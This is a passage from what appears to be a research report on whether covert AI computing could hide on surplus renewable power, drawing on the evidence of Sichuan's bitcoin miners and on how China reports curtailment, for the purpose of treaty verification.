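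Yang and Chien were more optimistic in 2016, when they found that adding servers at wind farms to an existing supercomputer could make it up to 34% more cost-effective than expanding it in the usual way. Most of that gain came from cheaper buildings rather than free electricity. In their model, a 4 MW system cost $21 million a year for hardware, another $21 million for the building and its power equipment, and only $2.1 million for power. Using containers and simple cooling cut the building cost to $2.3 million. The gain also depended on the 80% duty factor. At 50% or less on a fixed daily cycle, the wind-farm servers did worse than the conventional expansion, and raising hardware prices by half removed the advantage even at 80%.

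None of this would necessarily stop a government that had decided to break a treaty. It might pay $535,000 an hour for computing that it could not get openly. But it could not easily buy more untracked chips, and at a 21% duty factor, a million hidden H100s would do about as much computing as 210,000 running full time.

### Training runs and work that can stop

The thousands of chips that train a large model exchange results many times a minute, so if part of the cluster loses power, the rest have to wait. Newkirk and colleagues note that the biggest training runs can take months of continuous operation. The chips also speed up and slow down together, so each server's demand can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds. A large grid can usually absorb those swings, although they strain it. A data centre on a private line from a wind farm needs batteries or similar equipment to smooth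 them, even while the wind is blowing.

A training run can still pause. The operators save its state as a checkpoint, switch off, and resume when power returns. Yang and Chien included a 1 MWh battery for a 4 MW system, which gives about fifteen minutes to save work and shut down. At the same ratio, a 100 MW site would need about 25 MWh, little more than 1% of the battery capacity it would need to run overnight.

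A training run that pauses whenever surplus power is unavailable takes about 4.8 times as long if there are five hours of surplus a day. A run at the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, would take 17 days on 10,000 H100s instead of three and a half. A run at the loosest, 10^27 operations, would take more than four and a half years on 100,000 H100s instead of just under one. Intermittent power would therefore do little to deter developers from exceeding a strict limit. It would do much more to deter them from exceeding a loose one, because newer models would probably have overtaken the result by the time the run finished.

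Moving a run to a site with surplus power does not help much at this scale. Tomei and colleagues propose moving a job only if the transfer takes less than a tenth of the time the destination has surplus power. A single-chip job with a 40 GB checkpoint takes 34 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link. The saved state from training a large language model can exceed 10 TB, which would take over two hours to send on the same link, nearly as long as the shortest Californian surplus. The researchers exclude training across many chips from their analysis because its state is scattered across the cluster and the overhead of moving and reassembling it would dominate.

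Intermittent power is better suited to work that splits into small independent pieces, such as adapting an existing model on a single chip, or inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. *XWind* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, proposes placing inference centres at wind farms and using software to send each request to a site with spare power. In a test on 64 chips set up to imitate three wind-powered sites, this routing cut the slowest response times by up to 52% compared with the best alternative.

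Their plan for getting steady power from wind is to keep each data centre small enough that the wind farm can fully power it about 80% of the time. Using a year of European wind records, they calculate that a group of such sites would have at least 70% of its intended power for 87–89% of the time. They count on batteries, the grid and rerouting to cover the rest.

The Microsoft design does not suit a site that depends on curtailed power. The grid is most likely to buy the output that a wind farm can almost always provide, while the surplus usually comes from the peaks. A data centre that used the steady output would reduce the farm's recorded sales, and one that used only the peaks would again have a low duty factor.

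### Trials of flexible data centres

Recent trials show that AI sites can reduce their demand quickly, but they don't show that sites can go without power for most of the day. Coskun (2025) reports that software cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality. A December 2025 trial in London cut the demand of 96 Nvidia chips by more than a third in under a minute, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says* reports that the cuts reached 40% in some of more than 200 simulated events, and that in one case the site held a 10% reduction for up to ten hours.

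These sites slowed or delayed less urgent jobs while critical ones carried on. A site running only on surplus power would have to cut its demand to zero for 19 hours a day. It would have to switch its servers off rather than leave them idle, because idle servers draw about 30% of full power, according to Reddy and colleagues, and restarting takes minutes.

Chien's group has moved towards keeping the computers running. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (Lin, 2025), co-written by Chien, notes that cloud companies want constant power because their machines are expensive and their customers expect constant service. It proposes batteries or generators that let a site vary how much power it takes from the grid without changing its computing. In the wind-heavy grid it models, getting the full benefit requires storage or generation equal to 21% of the data centres' daily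 consumption, though a site with only five hours of surplus needs 79%.

### What each arrangement adds to be seen

**Running only in the surplus** requires the fewest kinds of equipment: servers, cooling, a line to the power plant and a small battery for safe shutdowns. The site's cooling fans would run when nearby wind or solar farms had power to spare and stop when they did not, a schedule few ordinary businesses would follow. Images taken at different times could show this pattern, but optical satellites work in daylight, so they would photograph a solar-fed site while it was running and might never photograph it stopped. The site would also need nearly five times as many chips as one that never stops to do the same computing, so investigators would have a bigger building and more purchases to find.

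**Batteries** would fill a large yard with containers. Newkirk and colleagues assume units that store about 5 MWh each, so the five-hour site would need about 380 of them, and a site prepared for a windless week about 3,400. The smaller yard would not stand out in the provinces with the most surplus electricity. Energy-Storage.news reports that more than 90% of storage projects in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang in 2025 were designed to run for four hours or longer, and that gigawatt-hour projects are becoming more common. An analyst would have to check whether the battery discharges to the grid in the evening, as others nearby do, or saves its energy for a facility next door.

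**Topping up from the grid** is the cheapest way to fill a long gap, and it puts the site back in the electricity accounts. The five-hour site would take 1,900 MWh a day from the public network, or 0.69 TWh a year, which would appear in the accounts as either use or losses. The load would also be unusual, because the site would draw grid power all night but not at noon.

Developers who want to avoid the grid usually turn to fuel. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centres, totalling about 90 GW, that plan to build their own supply from sources such as gas turbines, generators and fuel cells. Solar is less common. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes an off-grid system for smaller data centres that the cloud company Crusoe built with a battery recycler. A site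 that burned fuel through every calm week would need a pipeline or regular deliveries, and its exhaust would be warm enough to detect.

Cost explains some of this preference. S&P Global (2026) estimates $130 per megawatt-hour for solar with batteries in Texas, against $61 for gas, and Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, concludes that none of nine on-site technologies beats a grid connection once a site's full costs are counted. Newkirk and colleagues, however, find solar with batteries the best choice in 85% of American locations, because it takes about two years to build and a grid connection can take five. All these estimates include the price of new panels. A site that used an existing farm's curtailed output would avoid that cost, and would not need to cover at least 9 square kilometres with 530 MW of new panels.

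**Spreading the work over several sites** provides power for more of the time, but leaves most of the chips idle. Yang and Chien found that at least one of two wind sites had negative-price power 30% of the time, and at least one of seven did 50% of the time. To use those hours fully, an operator would need a complete set of chips at every site, most of which would be idle at any given time. Spreading out solar sites helps even less, because the sun sets in Urumqi only about an hour and a half later than in Hohhot, so farms across northern China have surplus power at nearly the same time. Each site could be small enough to escape satellite searches, but there would be more places where an informant could work, and the sites would be connected by fast data links that remote power plants have no obvious need for.

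### Declared data centres in the same provinces

China is building data centres near its surplus wind and solar power. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered them to eight national hubs, and new ones there must get more than 80% of their power from green sources, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, interprets the five-year energy plan released in June 2026 as treating computing as a source of demand that can absorb spare wind and solar power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and reports suggest that Qinghai and Xinjiang will get more data centres.

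Huawei's campus at Horinger, outside Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the best documented of these. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had 170 MW of servers with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and expected it to have 351 MW by early 2028. Its Huawei chips need about 2.1 kW for each H100's worth of computing, excluding cooling. H100 sites need about 1.3 kW including cooling, so a covert site built on Chinese chips would need at least 60% more electricity for the same work.

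Epoch AI dated each stage of construction from satellite images, company disclosures and other records. Land clearing began in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, as shown by its finished structure and the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in the images. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers but not above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* labels substations, on-site power, backup power and cooling as separate features.

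Horinger runs even when there is no surplus power. Its buildings have backup generators, and a nearby wind, solar and storage station is part of a demonstration project to supply the wider cluster with green energy. Because the chips are too expensive to leave idle, the owner puts the site near cheap power and also makes sure the supply is constant.

The policy removes what might have been a useful warning sign for verifiers. The new energy plan promotes "green direct connection", which links a wind or solar plant straight to a user, and Ma notes that the previous plan never mentioned it. A private line from a solar farm to a data centre would once have been hard to explain, but in Inner Mongolia it may now be a model project. Inspectors would have to check whether the servers it supplies match what the owner has declared.

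## What bitcoin mining on Sichuan's surplus hydropower showed

Bitcoin mining is the only industry that has moved computing on a large scale to follow surplus electricity. Until 2021, Chinese miners took their machines to Sichuan's dams for the summer rainy season, and many bought power directly from small hydro stations, bypassing the grid company. When the government cracked down on mining, officials had to search for computing that did not use the public grid. That search is the closest thing to a test of what traces such sites leave.

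### Cheap power in the wet season

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep its ledger, and before one of them can add a block (a new page of transactions), it has to find a number that solves a puzzle, which it can do only by guessing. The first to succeed earns new bitcoins, so miners run specialised machines that only make these guesses. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

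Electricity was most of a miner's cost. In 2017 the operator of a mine in Danba, a mountain county in western Sichuan, said producing one bitcoin cost about 20,000 yuan, of which 15,000 went on power, according to Caixin Global's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017). Power was therefore 75% of the cost, compared with about 7% at a typical American AI site. At that share, halving the price of power cut a miner's total costs by more than a third.

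TechNode reported in July 2020 that wet-season electricity prices in Sichuan fell as low as $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, about an eighth of what Epoch AI assumes an American AI site pays. In the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*, the founder of one mining service explained that the dams generate three times as much power in the high-flow months, while summer air conditioning raises electricity use by only 30%.

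### Private lines and registered parks

Many miners bought electricity directly from a small hydro station next door, bypassing the State Grid. A news photograph from September 2016 shows a mine beside a hydroelectric plant in Ngawa, in the north of the province. Buying directly was cheaper because the State Grid charges for its services (Barrett, 2021, *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of*), and a private deal with a power station avoided the charge. TechNode called the practice illegal, while The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* called it common and a grey area.

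Some hydropower plants kept supplying mines directly after the surplus ended. In Danba, six of the nine small hydro generators connected to the local utility's network were powering mines in November 2017, although they had agreed to serve residents before businesses. Rivers were low, the county was short of power and people were complaining. The utility hurriedly drafted a notice that called mining illegal, but an executive later told Caixin Global that the wording was a mistake. In another shortage, Sichuan authorities fined two power plants a total of $140,000 for supplying unlicensed mines, according to Finance Magnates.

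The province also tried to bring the miners onto the public grid. In 2019 it designated six remote areas as "model zones" to absorb extra hydropower, and in April 2020 several prefectures announced plans for industrial parks near the dams. Mines in the parks registered with the government and paid a premium for a stable supply from the State Grid. Official support was hesitant. The planning documents mentioned blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, but not mining, and in May the provincial finance authority asked prefectures to withdraw from the industry. The list of companies chosen for the parks, published a month later, included several mines.

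Project labels were unreliable even in this official scheme. The blogger Colin Wu found that five projects labelled "big data" in Liangshan, one of the zones, were mining farms.

In June 2020, Sichuan's grid operator expected mining's electricity use to double within a year as farms joined the parks. Some of that growth would probably come from existing mines switching from private lines to the metered grid, rather than from new demand.

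### Tracking miners through their pools

Rauchs (2021), of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, located bitcoin miners using data from mining pools rather than electricity meters. A lone machine might guess for years without winning anything, so miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards. Their machines connect to the pool over the internet, and each connection's address shows roughly where the machine is. Four pools with about 37% of the bitcoin network's computing power gave Cambridge their data.

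The 2020 figures show mining moving from Xinjiang to Sichuan during the wet season. Sichuan's share of China's mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the season to 61.1% at the peak, while the share of Xinjiang, where mines ran mainly on coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data-centre industry, puts China's mining load at about 5 GW when the country dominated bitcoin mining. If the load was still 5 GW in 2020, Sichuan's mines went from using 0.7 GW to 3.1 GW within a few months.

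TechNode repeated a claim that miners used as much as 10% of Sichuan's electricity. The province consumed 286.5 TWh in 2020, according to the Sichuan provincial government, an average of 33 GW. Mines drawing 3.1 GW at the height of the season would have used about 9% of that average, so 10% is plausible for a summer month but too high for the whole year.

The miners used surplus hydropower for only part of the year. After the rains, they moved machines back north to run on coal. Mining hardware was cheap enough to keep in a tin shed, yet its owners hauled it across China twice a year rather than leave it idle for seven months. Owners of AI chips, which cost more, would be even less willing to leave them idle through a dry season.

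Cambridge's method can put miners in the wrong place if they connect through a virtual private network or another proxy service. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the data put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. The data are also incomplete, since pools with 63% of the network's computing power contributed nothing. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) criticises earlier research for relying on such partial data.

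These problems are probably minor for 2020, when mining was legal in China and few miners had a strong reason to disguise their location. Other reports also describe the same movement. On 16 May 2021, for example, the State Grid in Aba county (another name for Ngawa) ordered energy-intensive firms in the hydropower parks to limit their electricity use, because hot weather had raised demand before the rains came. The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021) reported that the network's hash rate had fallen by nearly 20% from the first half of the month. The cap was not the only cause, because some miners in Xinjiang were unplugging machines at the time to take them to Sichuan.

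### The 2021 ban

By then the surplus that had attracted the miners was shrinking. *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* (Barrett, 2021) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that Yunnan's hydropower supply in April was 11% lower than two years before. Demand there had risen 30% that year. The number of aluminium smelters had grown from three in 2019 to eight, and they used 18% of the province's output. Miners brought few jobs, and the consultant David Fishman told Barrett that Sichuan no longer needed them to solve an oversupply problem.

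In May 2021 China's cabinet, the State Council, promised to crack down on bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia banned it, but Sichuan hesitated. Forkast's *Chinese province's hydropower gives hope to crypto miners following crackdown elsewhere* describes a leaked document that scheduled a meeting on 2 June for grid companies and electricity traders to discuss how much hydropower would be wasted if every mine closed. The meeting ended without a decision, and miners heard that they might be able to keep operating until September.

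On 18 June, Sichuan's energy bureau and its planning commission ordered state-owned power companies to cut off 26 listed mining companies by 20 June. According to The Block, most of these mining companies had permission to operate in the hydropower parks. They had applied, registered and paid the premium, which probably made them the first targets, because the government had their names and the State Grid supplied their power.

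The order also required power companies and local governments to look for other mines on their networks, disconnect any they found and report on progress by 25 June. The Block expected the order to work less well against mines that bought power privately from small stations. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cited Chinese media reports that power to every mine in the province stopped at midnight on 20 June, but the provincial authorities did not have a full list of the mines.

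In June 2021 several news sites reported that Yunnan had banned mining, then withdrew the story because the notice behind it appeared to be fake. The province's energy authority confirmed by telephone for Forkast's *Chinese province of Yunnan puts crypto mining under the microscope* that it had ordered inspections of miners' power use. The inspectors' first target was mines supplied directly by power stations instead of through the grid. Barrett noted that forcing miners onto the grid would also make them easier to ban later.

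By the end of September, Yunnan had found 246 small and midsize hydro stations supplying miners and told them to stop. The authority expected this to save up to 2 TWh a year, according to Forkast's *China's Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. That is an average of at most 228 MW, or less than 1 MW per station. Even if the stations sold to miners only in the five wet months, each would have supplied about 2 MW, far below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. By contrast, the 35 mining companies that Inner Mongolia shut down between January and April had used 5.2 TWh a year, an average of 17 MW each.

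On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and ten other authorities extended the crackdown to the whole country.

### Mining in China since the ban

The fall in the network's total hash rate shows that most Chinese mines did stop, at least for a while. Anyone can estimate this rate from the difficulty of the puzzle and the speed at which miners solve it, and proxies can't disguise it. It fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, about two-thirds below its level in early May. A single day's estimate is noisy, but China's share of the network had been 46% in April, and such a large fall would be hard to explain if many Chinese machines had kept running.

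The table combines Cambridge's figures up to January 2022 with later figures from Luxor, a mining services company. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because Luxor's estimates draw on machine sales and the software that miners install as well as pool data (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026).

| Date | China's share of global mining | China's hash rate (EH/s) |
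|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – |
| April 2021 | 46% | – |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

China's share of world bitcoin mining cannot have risen from zero to 22% in a month, so the zero was wrong, and the true figure is unknown. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites so quickly. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining behind foreign proxies and later switched to Chinese ones. Miners have a financial reason to prefer a nearby proxy, because a slow connection raises the risk that a block arrives too late to earn its reward. Some machines may also have stopped in June and restarted over the summer in new places.

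The revival has lasted five years. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) ranked China third in bitcoin mining, behind the United States and Russia, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) still ranks it third. If Chinese machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, about the same as models from the early 2020s, their 115 EH/s takes 2.3 to 3.5 GW. That is around twice what the estimated one million untraceable AI chips worldwide would draw if they were all H100s.

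Outsiders can estimate this hidden load for the whole country but cannot say where it is, because Luxor publishes no breakdown within China. TheEnergyMag's contacts in the hardware trade repeatedly pointed to Xinjiang, and anonymous posts on X claimed that police there had raided several farms and seized hundreds of thousands of machines. TheEnergyMag could not verify either account. Philpot attributes China's 8% decline over the year to June 2026 to continued enforcement in Xinjiang.

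### How officials found hidden mines

Chinese officials found mines through their electricity suppliers. Yunnan's authorities inspected hydro stations, and in Danba the utility knew which generators on its network were supplying mines. After the ban, the energy regulator fined a hydro plant in Hubei province 43,493 yuan and confiscated the 21,747 yuan it had earned from miners, Forkast reported in 2022. The regulator could therefore catch very small sales, since even at Sichuan's lowest wet-season price that income would have bought only about 330 MWh, enough to run a 1 MW mine for two weeks.

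Inner Mongolia also encouraged citizens to report illegal mines, and its largest city, Baotou, asked them to watch especially for mines posing as data centres to get cheaper land and electricity and lower taxes, according to the South China Morning Post.

By mid-2021 Sichuan had listed 5,131 small hydro stations for environmental "rectification" and suspended 1,360 of them, Forkast reported. The province did not mention mining, and the suspensions may have been unrelated to it. But an inspector looking for stations that supplied miners directly would have had thousands to check in Sichuan alone.

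None of these accounts describes an official finding a mine by studying generation or curtailment statistics.

### Whether hydropower figures showed the miners

Mines in the parks bought electricity from the State Grid, so their consumption would have been recorded. Mines on direct supply could have shown up in the official figures only as a reduction in spilled water, and there is little sign of such a reduction.

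The wet-season migration could have added at most about 2.3 GW to Sichuan's demand, or 8.5 TWh over five months. Against China's 2024 hydropower output of 1,424 TWh, that would raise the national utilisation rate, the share of available water energy that dams turn into electricity, by about 0.6 percentage points. The real effect must have been smaller, because this estimate assumes that the load stayed at its peak all season and used only electricity from water that would otherwise have gone to waste.

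The official rate changes by more than that for reasons other than mining. It rose by 0.73 points in 2020, to 96.61%, according to the Chinese government (2021). Utilisation on the main rivers rose by another 1.5 points in 2021, to 97.9%, according to the government's annual review of renewable power, *2021年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2022), even though the miners left halfway through the wet season. If they had been absorbing much of the spill, it should have increased when they left. Drought and growing demand probably caused the rise in utilisation. From this series alone, an analyst would have concluded that nothing unusual happened in 2021, or that something had started using more of the water.

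The later of the two publications implies a rate of 96.4% for 2020, about 0.2 points below the earlier figure, perhaps because it covers only the main rivers. The difference amounts to around 3 TWh, more than all the direct supply found in Yunnan.

Sichuan's own spill figures had a much bigger gap. An official table for the first nine months of 2017, on the website of Guizhou province's energy bureau, gives Sichuan 12.4 TWh of spilled water and a utilisation rate of 88%. But Sichuan's dams delivered 233 TWh to the grid, so a rate of 88% would mean about 32 TWh of spill. According to a footnote, the 12.4 TWh counts only "peak-regulation" spill, the water that dams let past when they reduce output at times of low demand. The same table lists 16 TWh of spill on the Dadu, a river whose dams are almost all in Sichuan. That is more than the 12.4 TWh given for the entire province.

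So the published volume left out nearly 20 TWh of spill, more than twice what the miners could have absorbed in a season. The table also counts only the electricity that dams delivered to the grid, which would exclude anything a station sent straight to a mine. Its data came from grid companies, the China Electricity Council and a national renewable energy centre, none of which had an obvious way to meter a private line.

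Mining may well have reduced waste in particular places. *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023) credits it with lowering curtailment in Yunnan in 2016. But Yunnan still spilled 24 TWh of hydropower in the first nine months of 2017. The mines on direct supply that the province's inspectors found in 2021 used about a twelfth of that amount in a year.

### Differences between mines and AI data centres

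The Sichuan case shows that computing can use gigawatts of surplus power without being recognisable in the national statistics. The same should be true of AI, since the statistics do not depend on what the machines compute. A steady 100 MW site would use only a small fraction of what the miners used.

Much of what made bitcoin miners mobile does not apply to AI data centres. Mining machines worked in sheds and could be running again soon after being moved by truck, whereas the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took about twenty months. Each guess a mining machine makes is independent of the last, so a mine can lose power at any moment without losing any work. Ethan Vera of Luxor told Philpot that miners can power down in an instant, which the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do. The London trial showed that AI clusters can shed part of their load within a minute.

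Miners also needed very little bandwidth, because a machine exchanges only short messages with its pool. They could therefore set up in mountain villages that were unsuitable for ordinary data centres. An AI site that served users would need a fast, permanent connection, but one that only trained models might not, since its operators could bring the data in on disks.

A covert AI data centre would be harder to detect than an underground bitcoin mine in one respect. Anyone can calculate the total computing power behind bitcoin from public data, and mining pools can see where their members appear to be. Without those two sources, outsiders would have had only rumours of China's underground mines. A covert AI data centre joins no public network or mining pool, so a verifier would start without even a national total of computing power.

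The miners were also hiding from the Chinese state, which could inspect dams, read grid companies' records, fine power plants and ask neighbours to inform. Yet perhaps 2 or 3 GW of illegal mining still operates in China. If the state itself were hiding a data centre, its inspectors and grid companies would be helping to conceal it, and a foreign verifier would have none of their powers unless a treaty granted them.

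In August 2022, normally the height of the wet season, heat and drought left Sichuan so short of electricity that the authorities ordered industries using nearly 7 GW to stop work, according to *Dual extremes led to severe power shortage in Sichuan, China* (Han and Chia, 2022). A government could exempt a secret site from such an order, but workers sent home from nearby factories might notice that the site still had power.

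Venezuela is the closest example of a state that mines bitcoin itself. It reaffirmed a ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose by about 20% between March and June. Philpot cites a researcher who believes that the government runs most of the country's mines, using electricity that power plants generate but the grid cannot take, while it cracks down on private miners who draw on household supply. The evidence for the increase comes from mining industry data, and Philpot could not tell whether the state had installed new machines or was supplying more power to existing ones.

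## How China measures and reports curtailment

China's grid companies tell wind and solar plants when to cut their output. They also estimate how much electricity was lost and report it to the regulator, which publishes a curtailment rate. Comparing that rate with an outside estimate requires knowing what the grid companies count, because a narrow definition or an unmeasured plant can lower the rate as much as a false report can.

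### The 2018 rules

The National Energy Administration wrote China's statistical rules for renewable power, and the National Bureau of Statistics approved them in July 2018. The rules define curtailed wind power as electricity that a wind farm could have generated but did not because of limits on transmission lines, the needs of safe grid operation "and other factors". Output lost to faults in the farm's own turbines does not count.

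The definition for solar is nearly the same, but it covers only centralised stations, the large plants built to sell to the grid. The reporting form has rows for the capacity and generation of "distributed" solar, which is mostly on rooftops, but no row for its curtailment. The regulator's 2022 rules for solar stations also leave distributed solar to separate regulations.

The rules use the standard formula for the curtailment rate. An official table of wind curtailment by province for the first nine months of 2017 shows that grid companies applied the formula as written. Gansu's wind farms generated 13.6 TWh and lost 6.74 TWh to curtailment, which gives 6.74 ÷ (13.6 + 6.74), or 33%, the rate in the table. The rates for the other ten provinces with a curtailment figure also match the formula to within a percentage point. The table has no national rate, but its totals imply 12.2%.

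The solar formula is less clear. It divides the losses of centralised stations by "actual photovoltaic generation" plus curtailed output, without specifying whether that generation includes rooftop solar. If a province's centralised stations generate 60 TWh and lose 6 TWh, while its rooftops generate 40 TWh, the rate is 9.1% without the rooftops and 5.7% with them. The regulator probably means to exclude rooftops, since the form calls the result the rate for centralised stations, but anyone converting a published solar rate into energy has to guess.

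Approval for the rules expired in July 2021, and a published successor is hard to find. The working definition has probably changed since then. Myllyvirta describes the current official data as covering only "system reasons", a phrase that does not appear in the 2018 text, which included "other factors" and so allowed for more causes.

### How grid companies estimate lost output

For wind, the 2018 rules refer to trial measures issued by China's former electricity regulator. The usual technique is the sample-turbine method, in which a few turbines keep running freely while the rest of the farm obeys the order to cut output. An invented farm of 100 turbines, each able to produce 2 MW, shows the steps:

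1. The grid orders the farm down to 84 MW. Five sample turbines ignore the order and average 1.2 MW each.
2. Five other turbines are broken, so 95 could run. At 1.2 MW each they could produce 114 MW.
3. The farm is producing 84 MW, so the curtailed power is 30 MW. If the order lasts five hours, the curtailed energy is 150 MWh.

The broken turbines could have added another 6 MW, but the definition of curtailment excludes it. A grid company could therefore report less curtailment by classing more turbines as broken, without changing any meter reading.

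The method is sensitive to the choice of samples because it subtracts one large number from another. If the five sample turbines stand in places that yield 5% more than the farm's average, the farm could really have produced 108.6 MW, and it lost 24.6 MW rather than 30 MW. A 5% error in possible output has become a 22% error in curtailment. In general:

relative error in curtailment = relative error in possible output ÷ share of output curtailed at the time

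With only a tenth of the output curtailed, the same 5% would make the curtailment figure wrong by half.

Output can differ a lot between turbines on one farm, because some stand on ridges and others in the slower air behind their neighbours. If output typically varies by 15% around the average, the mean of five randomly chosen turbines will typically be off by 15% ÷ √5, or 6.7%. Farms usually use the same sample turbines every month, so the error does not average out over time. It does average out over hundreds of farms if it is as likely to be too high as too low. The national figure can therefore be fairly accurate while the figure for a particular farm is poor, which makes it harder to verify curtailment at a single farm.

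One bias should make estimates of possible output too high everywhere. When most of a farm's turbines cut their output, they take less energy out of the wind, so sample turbines downwind of them get stronger wind than they would if the whole farm were running. This raises the official curtailment figure, so it can't explain why that figure is lower than outside estimates.

Ding, Lü and colleagues (2016), in *采用样板机法计算风电场弃风电量的实测数据统计分析*, used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to see how much the answer varies, to analyse measured data on the sample-turbine method. The team was from Gansu's grid company and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and State Grid partly funded the work. Gansu had some of the worst curtailment in the country at the time, so its grid company had an interest in the method's accuracy, and it also reported the results.

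The 2018 rules do not name a method for solar. The obvious equivalents are to leave a block of panels unrestricted and scale up its output, or to calculate possible output from measured sunlight. Both need adjustments for dust, temperature and the age of the panels. The omission matters more now than it did in 2018 because solar losses are now at least as large as wind losses.

### From the power plant to the regulator

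The figures come from State Grid, China Southern Grid, Inner Mongolia's own power company and some smaller local grids. Each sends a monthly form to the National Energy Administration by the tenth of the following month and a yearly form by 10 March. The survey also covers power producers, but only the grid companies fill in the forms on wind and solar operation.

Besides the curtailment rate, the wind form has separate entries for the electricity the turbines generated, the electricity metered at the grid connection, the power the farm used to run itself, and the volume curtailed. If a wind farm also supplied a data centre over a private line that left the farm before the grid meter, and everyone filled in the form honestly, generation would exceed the sum of grid deliveries and the farm's own use by roughly the amount the data centre took. The solar form has no entry for own use, so a similar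 excess would be harder to interpret.

These detailed figures stay inside the government. Under the rules, the regulator shares monthly energy data with its own departments and regional offices over an internal network, and does not publish the survey's statistics on generation, output or sales. The statistics bureau receives generation and utilisation by region. The public mostly sees a percentage and has to calculate the curtailed volume from it.

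Under the rules, software at the grid company checks the form for implausible entries, staff and a manager review it, and the regulator's renewables department reviews it again. These checks test whether the numbers look reasonable, but none requires an independent measurement at the plant or a comparison with weather records.

Coverage also depends on whether a plant has a contract with a grid company. The government's 2021 model agreement between grid operators and the wind and solar plants they direct applies to plants that supply the public network. It allows a simplified version for small plants connected at 10 kilovolts or below. A solar farm supplying only a single private user would have no such agreement, and probably no grid company would report on it. A farm that sold most of its output to the grid and diverted the rest would still be included in the reporting.

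### Losses the official figure leaves out

The official data sensibly exclude output lost to equipment faults, since a broken turbine could not have produced electricity anyway. According to Myllyvirta, they also leave out some of the output lost to market trading, grid-connection conditions and other "special" causes. These losses are curtailment in the ordinary sense, because the plant could have run but the grid or market did not take its power.

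Curtailment figures can leave out power that goes unsold in market trading. When a grid company must buy all of a plant's output at a fixed price, any cut is the grid's doing. A solar farm that has to sell in a market may ask for more than buyers will pay at noon, or sign contracts for less than it can produce, and the authorities can treat the unsold output as a commercial decision. China has recently moved existing wind and solar plants from the fixed-price system to the market. Most provinces finalised their plans for doing so only in late 2025, so the excluded amount has probably grown in 2026. The authorities do not publish it.

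Connection conditions could apply to a plant that joined the grid before its planned power line was ready and accepted a limit on its output in return. The plant lacks transmission capacity, which is the most common reason for curtailment, but the loss also follows from an agreement the owner signed. "Special" causes are even vaguer, which gives the people who fill in the form the most discretion.

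A hypothetical wind farm shows how much the classification can matter. In one month, its working turbines could have generated 97 GWh, but it generated 78 GWh.

| Cause of the loss | Lost output (GWh) | Curtailment rate if counted together with the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| System reasons | 8 | 9.3% |
| Market trading | 6 | 15.2% |
| Connection conditions | 5 | 19.6% |

The official rate would be 9.3%, while an outsider who knew only the weather and the farm's output would estimate about 20%. Both figures would be correct by their own definitions, so a gap like this can arise without dishonesty. The real proportions are unknown, so this example doesn't estimate how much of the actual gap the exclusions explain.

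Wang (2024), in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, loosely described the utilisation rate as the share of total generation that is put to use. Taken literally, this would leave out curtailment, because a plant never generates the electricity it curtails.

### Spilled water and small dams

The 2018 rules have forms for wind, solar, solar thermal, biomass and geothermal energy, but none for hydropower. Spill figures come from other sources, and their scope varies. The 2017 table that understated Sichuan's spill counted only water that dams spilled when demand was low, while the annual review for 2021 covered the main rivers.

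In principle, lost hydropower is easier to calculate than lost wind, because an operator knows how much water went past the turbines and how far it fell. Ignoring small losses in the pipes:

power in kilowatts = 9.81 × flow in cubic metres per second × drop in metres × turbine efficiency

A dam that spills 100 cubic metres of water a second over a drop of 100 metres, with turbines that are 90% efficient, loses about 88 MW of output. The cause is again harder to determine. A flood can bring more water than the turbines could use at full power, a turbine may be under repair, or the operator may have to release water for fish or farms downstream. Only the remaining spillage is curtailment, so statisticians who separate these cases differently will get different volumes for the same river.

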